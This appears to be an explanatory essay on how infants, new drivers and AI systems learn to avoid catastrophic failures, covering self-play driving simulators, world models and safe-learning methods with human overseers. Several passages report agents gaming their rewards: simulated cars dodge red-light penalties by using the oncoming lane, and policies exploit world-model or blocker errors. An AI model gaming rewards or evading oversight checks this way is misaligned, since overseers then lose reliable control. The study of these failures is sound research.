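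On real slopes, advice works best for babies who already have experience. Experienced 18-month-old walkers followed their mothers' advice only when a slope was at the limit of their ability, and decided for themselves when it was clearly safe or clearly too steep. New walkers went over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and on more than half when their mothers told them not to. Karasik and colleagues then tested 30 babies at a real drop and again found that new walkers took advice inconsistently.

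The best evidence for LeCun's premise comes from experiments that measure how long babies look at an event. In the early 1990s, Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues found that babies of about three months looked longer when a box stayed up in mid-air than when it rested on a platform. By about six and a half months, babies also looked longer when a box stayed up with only a small part of its base on the platform. The babies had learned something about support before most of them could crawl, although the older ones could already pick things up and drop them.

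Schmuckler and Adolph doubt that looking times can support such a strong conclusion. Researchers call longer looking "surprise", but when they check babies' faces, they often find no sign of it. Even if the babies do expect an unsupported box to fall, Adolph's crawlers were older and still went into the gap, so babies can evidently know what will happen to a box without knowing what will happen to their own bodies.

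Moving may even help babies understand what they watch. *Dangerous Ground*, a study of how babies respond to other characters' risky actions, found no consistent response to the danger among ten-month-olds. It suggests that babies come to understand such danger from their own experience of moving with and without support, or from how their carers react.

### What a learner driver brings

LeCun's teenager has spent years moving around and riding in cars. The teenager also understands language, so an instructor can explain black ice in a sentence without anyone having to skid on it.

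Twenty hours is also on the low side. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency puts the average at about 45 hours of lessons plus 22 hours of private practice, more than three times LeCun's figure.

During these hours, somebody else prevents many of the failures. Gershon and colleagues (2018), in *Crash Risk and Risky Driving Behavior Among Adolescents During Learner and Independent Driving Periods*, put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia. The rate of crashes and near misses was about eight times higher in the first three months after getting a licence than in the last three months as learners. The adult in the passenger seat probably accounts for much of the difference, by warning the driver and choosing easier roads. Some teenagers may also take more risks when nobody is watching.

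New drivers then improve by driving. In *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months of driving*, Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) found that the crash rate of new drivers in Nova Scotia, Canada, fell by about 40% over their first seven months. These drivers had already watched other people drive for years, so a few more months of watching are unlikely to explain such a rapid fall. Practice is the obvious explanation, though some drivers may have become more careful after the novelty wore off.

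The example of the teenage driver supports part of LeCun's argument. People learn to drive without thousands of crashes, and what they learned beforehand must be a large part of the reason, but much of that earlier learning came from acting rather than watching.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook with the cliff grid, disagrees with LeCun about where that earlier learning comes from. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that babies try things, such as waving their hands and moving their eyes, with no examples of the right movements to copy. He also said that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

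Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, set out what this means for AI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data and that copying people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as a person's heart rate or an exam result. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error.

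LeCun has a good reply to part of this. AlphaProof can fail 100 million times because a failed proof harms nobody, but a car can't learn about cliffs that way. The experiments on support also fit his premise about babies, if we accept looking times as evidence. Sutton complains that language models learn what a person would say instead of what will happen. That complaint is much weaker against models trained on video, because video shows what happens.

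Sutton and LeCun are closer on world models than their slogans suggest. In the same interview, Sutton said that an agent needs a model of what its actions lead to, and that it should learn this model from everything it senses, of which reward is only a small part. In Silver and Sutton's essay, agents also plan with such models. LeCun co-wrote the paper by Dupoux and colleagues, which proposes one system that learns from observation, another that learns from action, and a third that switches between them. They still disagree about how much a learner can get from recordings of others before it has to act for itself, and about whether reward should train its behaviour directly.

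The evidence from kittens and babies supports Sutton on the first point. Those that had moved about by themselves avoided the edge, while most of those that had only watched did not. The evidence supports LeCun on the role of failure, because avoidance didn't depend on having fallen. Walk and Gibson's dark-reared kittens repeatedly walked onto the deep side, and the glass held them up every time. Judged by reward alone, this experience should have taught them that the drop was safe, but they still learned to avoid it.

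A child therefore learns from huge numbers of interactions and thousands of small, mostly harmless falls, while other people prevent most of the fatal ones. Watching and listening can then warn the child about snakes, black ice and other things too dangerous to try. An AI system that only watched would lack the years of safe practice that help a child use those warnings.

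## Can the failures happen where they do no harm?

Engineers can give a machine a safe place to fail, much as adults do for toddlers. The machine can practise in a hand-programmed simulator, inside the predictions of a learned world model, or in the real world with a guard that stops dangerous actions.

### 1.6 billion kilometres for $8,000

Researchers at Apple wrote a simulator, GIGAFLOW, and used it to teach a neural network to drive by trial and error. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, that used no recordings of human drivers. The run took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of under $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the whole run.

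The method is self-play, in which a learner practises against copies of itself. One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, up to 150 at a time, and the program runs 38,400 such towns at once. As the network improves, the traffic it practises in improves too. To keep the traffic varied, the researchers gave each road user different reward settings, so some drive cautiously and others tend to run red lights. By design, up to 5% of drivers are occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random.

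Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't say how many crashes happened in training. If there was one every 1,600 km, which is a guess, there would have been a million, and each would have cost less than a cent. Even the few million falls in LeCun's largest estimate would be affordable in this simulator.

Once the network can drive, most of its experience is uneventful, as it was when Lipton and colleagues' game-playing networks forgot their falls. GIGAFLOW's training program therefore estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the network predicted, and discards actions where the difference is very small. This removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles training speed. In a shorter experiment, a version trained without the filter scored much lower on one set of test routes.

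The researchers tested the finished network on three benchmarks from other groups, without training it further. The earlier systems in the table were each designed or trained for one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA: long routes through simulated towns | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan: short scenes based on recorded traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax: 8-second scenes based on Waymo's recordings | 94.3 | 99.2 |

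The researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves, but the benchmark also reports collisions separately. An imitation learner collided in 4.59% of the Waymax scenes, and GIGAFLOW's network in 0.43%. The network, which had crashed many times in simulation, clearly did better on this measure than the learner that had copied human drivers, though the two systems differ in more than their training.

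In a long test inside GIGAFLOW, the cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. But the test was much easier than real traffic. Every driver was a copy of the same network, and the researchers set them all to be cautious, removed the random disturbances used in training, and let the cars make decisions more often.

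### What the builders already knew

GIGAFLOW's network had to crash to learn that it should stay on the road, but its builders already knew this. They wrote a reward with nine parts, including penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The program detects a car leaving the road mainly by checking whether its centre and four corners are on the road surface. It doesn't simulate what happens next, so driving off a cliff gets the same penalty as driving over a kerb unless an engineer sets a different one.

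Smaller choices also required knowledge of driving. The researchers kept simulated red lights to ten seconds or less, because a learner that discounts later rewards might run a long red light to reach its goal sooner. Late in training, crashes became so rare that faults in the simulator caused a large share of them. Some map files had gaps of under a millimetre between lanes, and the program treated a car above one of these gaps as off the road. The researchers watched videos of crashes to find and fix such faults.

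The builders also have to supply the physics. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with other software and a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. In early experiments, their simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible in reality. The simulated tyres never lost their grip, so no number of trials could have taught the cars to slow down for a bend, the example in LeCun's position paper.

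The researchers then added friction. On a flat bend, the highest speed at which a car can stay on course is

v = √(μ·g·r)

where μ is the friction between tyres and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the radius of the bend. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random μ between 0.7 and 1.3. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, a μ of 0.7 allows about 67 km/h. Ice has a μ of roughly 0.1, which allows only 25 km/h, so a policy trained in the improved simulator could still leave an icy road at a speed that had always been safe in practice.

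The networks trained by Sisask and colleagues scored about 30 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. They were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had trained on much less driving, 630 years for one network and 57 for the other. Some of the failures came from a loophole in the reward. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalizes cars for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others probably arose because CARLA defines a violation differently.

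The cars also learned to avoid each other without learning the right of way. In 63 test scenes, a car on a side road met one on the main road. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the network, the outcome changed in only one scene. Such habits can work among copies of the same network, but a human on the main road would not expect to give way.

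*SPACeR* (2025) similarly criticises self-play in general because a policy that maximises reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it rewards driving that is likely under a model of human drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of human driving data to self-play. Both methods use observation to teach the policy conventions that it doesn't learn from crashes alone.

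GIGAFLOW also leaves out most of perception. It gives the network the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to infer from its sensors. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), all earlier self-play results in driving depended on simplified inputs like these. That paper's system learns from simulated images using a version of DAgger, the imitation method in which an expert labels situations that the learner reaches. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for training only on synthetic maps, though GIGAFLOW's network later did well on maps of real cities. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that they worked entirely in simulation, and that anyone who wants to make claims about real roads must first use methods for transferring a policy to them.

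### Roads generated from video

Waymo, whose robotaxis already carry passengers, calls simulation one of the three pillars of its approach to safety (Waymo, 2026). In the announcement quoted in Feedbagel's *Waymo Introduces World Model*, the company says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously on real roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, which generates camera images and readings from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. A simulation can follow a real event and then change it, for example by adding a car driving the wrong way.

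Waymo uses worlds generated by Genie 3 to train its technology on rare cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never observed. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars have never seen* lists elephants and tornadoes among the scenes Genie 3 can generate, and reports that Waymo attributes the model's knowledge of the world to training on a very large and varied collection of videos.

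Here, the driving system practises in scenes generated through learning from observation. A video of a tornado shows what one looks like, but not how its wind would affect a particular car's steering. A generated scene can therefore look convincing and still teach the system the wrong response.

### Practising inside predictions

Dreamer 4, another Google DeepMind system, learned its world model entirely from recordings and practised only inside that model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set it the task of finding a diamond in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The recordings were 2,541 hours of play that VPT's developers had collected from paid players.

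The world model first learned to predict how the game would look after each action. The researchers then added a policy, which learned to copy the players, and a reward model, which learned to predict when a player had completed a task. After that, the policy began to practise:

1. **Encode.** The system takes a moment from the recordings and compresses the video frames into lists of numbers.
2. **Predict.** The policy chooses an action, and the world model predicts what the player would see next. The two repeat this to produce an imagined sequence of play.
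3. **Score.** The reward model scores each imagined moment, and another network estimates the rewards that would come later.
4. **Update.** Training makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and less likely if they turned out worse.

The update minimises

½·(average of ln π(a|s) over worse-than-expected actions) − ½·(average of ln π(a|s) over the others) + 0.3·KL(π ‖ π₀)

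Here π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the one that copied the players. KL measures how far π has moved from π₀. If π always chooses an action that π₀ would choose half the time, the last term is about 0.2. If π₀ would choose it only once in 1,000 times, the last term is about 2.1. The policy can therefore improve on the players, but the last term penalizes it for doing things they hardly ever did.

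Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation learner built on Google's Gemma 3 model made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better after practising inside its predictions than it did with imitation alone, and it improved most on the items that were hardest to get. It had no failures in the real game during training, but it failed to find a diamond in more than 99% of the test games.

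When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings, the world model's predictions improved 85% to 100% as much as when they supplied all the actions, depending on the measure. Assran and colleagues' robot planner also learned mostly from video without actions.

### When the policy exploits the model's mistakes

A policy that practises inside a world model maximises predicted reward, so training pushes it towards situations where the predictions are too high. Suppose 100 routes are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The route with the highest score will be overrated by about 25 points on average. With 10,000 routes, that rises to about 39 points, because a wider search is more likely to include a large overestimate.

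Suppose the recordings contain no falls, and the model predicts that the ground continues beyond the edge of a cliff. Cutting across the gap then looks like a shortcut, and more practice in the model makes the policy more likely to take it. The robot dog in *DayDreamer* kept acting in the real world, so its falls could correct its model. A driving policy trained only on recordings gets no such correction until it drives a real car.

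The penalty for departing from the players' behaviour partly protects Dreamer 4 by keeping the policy near situations that the recordings cover. While the policy was learning to copy the players, Hafner and colleagues trained it on a selection of recordings full of successes, but they trained the world model on an ordinary sample because too many successes would have made its predictions optimistic. A model of mountain driving that learned mostly from trips that ended well would also make optimistic predictions.

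The researchers also tested what happens when part of the world is missing from the recordings. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look nothing like its ordinary landscape. A model trained without any video of the Nether generated Nether scenes poorly. Another model, trained on video of both regions but with actions recorded only in the ordinary landscape, still got 76% to 80% of the improvement that comes from having all the actions. A model could therefore work out what actions would do in a place it had seen only on video, but it needed that video. This suggests that other people's footage of mountain roads could be useful to a self-driving car even without a record of their steering.

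Dreamer 4's model also has a short memory. It bases its predictions on the last 9.6 seconds. That is much longer than in earlier Minecraft models, but the model could still lose track of a cliff edge that stayed hidden for longer.

A simulator for training also has to report what happened. GIGAFLOW stores the position of every car, so its program can check whether one has left the road. A model that generates only video doesn't store positions, so another learned model has to judge from the images whether a car has left the road, and the policy can exploit that model's mistakes too. In a 2026 survey of 163 papers that built world models, Wang and colleagues found only six with a way to look up the state of individual objects or physical quantities while the model runs. They recorded unclear cases separately, so the true number could be higher.

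Physics was a main contribution of 17% of the 200 works in the survey, and control over what the model generates was a main contribution of 62.5%. These percentages measure what researchers have worked on, so a model could have good physics even if that wasn't a main contribution of its paper.

### Real trials with a limit on harm

When a learner has to practise in the real world, engineers often state the safety requirement as a constraint:

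maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The cost could be 1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, and d is the highest average cost the engineers will accept. If d is 0.001 per trip, a policy can let the car fall once in 1,000 trips and still satisfy the constraint, which means about 1,000 falls in a million trips. Setting d to zero rules out every policy with any chance of a fall, so the only policy left might be to keep the car parked.

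A common way to train under this constraint is to maximise

reward − λ·(cost − d)

where λ is the price of a fall. The training program raises λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. But λ rises only after the learner has had too many falls, so a policy that satisfies the constraint at the end of training may have broken it many times along the way. To prevent those falls, something has to stop a dangerous action before it takes effect.

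In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a learner play Atari games for about four hours and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a second network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. In Pong, where the danger was easy to recognise, this prevented every catastrophe, while a learner that relied on penalties alone kept repeating some. When the dangers were more complicated, the blocker reduced catastrophes but didn't eliminate them, because the learner came across situations that the blocker misjudged, much as a policy can exploit the errors in a world model.

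Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments. The blocker has to be trained on examples of danger, which are rare. Suppose it needs 1,000 examples and the learner makes ten decisions a second. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, the overseer has to watch for about 280 hours. If it is one in a million, the job takes about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. A learner that improves under supervision makes dangerous choices less often, so collecting the examples takes even longer.

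An overseer can also show the learner what to do instead. In the robot-training method HIL-SERL, a person watches a robot arm practise and steers it when it goes wrong. The robot learns from both these corrections and its own attempts. HIL-SERL's developers reported near-perfect success on tasks including precise assembly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. However, the person has to pay attention throughout and react in time. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second, so an overseer who needs a second to notice a skid and respond may be too late.

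### Asking before acting

A learner can give the person more time by asking for help before it acts. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this works even when some mistakes are permanent. Over time, the learner asks less and less often, and the average reward it loses per step, compared with the mentor it asks, approaches zero.

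A short calculation shows why this limits catastrophes. Suppose the mentor drives as well as possible and never falls, and the learner loses one point at every step after a fall. If the learner has a probability q of falling during the first half of T steps, its average total loss is at least q·T/2. This loss can grow more slowly than T only if q shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The guarantee requires a mentor who can answer whenever the learner asks, and whose policy is simple enough to learn. The learner must also be able to apply answers from one situation to similar ones. An icy bend that looks like a dry one breaks this last condition, because the learner may apply the answer for the dry bend instead of asking. The guarantee also covers only long-run behavior, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many questions a car would need to ask before it could safely drive alone.

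The proof compares the learner with its mentor, so it doesn't rule out accidents that the mentor would also have. This limitation is mild for the cliff, because almost any adult can tell the car not to drive over the edge, but it matters more for dangers that people don't yet recognise.

### Failures after training

Simulators, world models and guards all keep failures down during training, but each relies on different knowledge and can fail for different reasons.

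| Where the learner practises | Its real failures in training | What people have to supply | Main way of going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed simulator | None | Maps, rules of movement and penalties | Real roads or drivers behave differently |
| Learned world model | None, if it uses only recordings | Recordings that cover the danger, and a way to score outcomes | The policy exploits wrong predictions |
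| Real world with a guard | Few, if the guard recognises danger in time | A person or program that can recognise danger | The guard misses a danger or reacts too late |

The zeros apply only until the car reaches a real road. Suppose its developers want to show that it crashes no more often than American drivers, who average 829,000 km per police-reported crash. To be 95% confident, they would need about 2.5 million km of real driving without such a crash, about three times that average. A safety driver could make the test less dangerous, but each time the driver took over, the developers would have to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

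GIGAFLOW can simulate the same distance for under $13. But a simulated kilometre is evidence about real driving only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes real crashes, and developers need data from real roads to check that it does.
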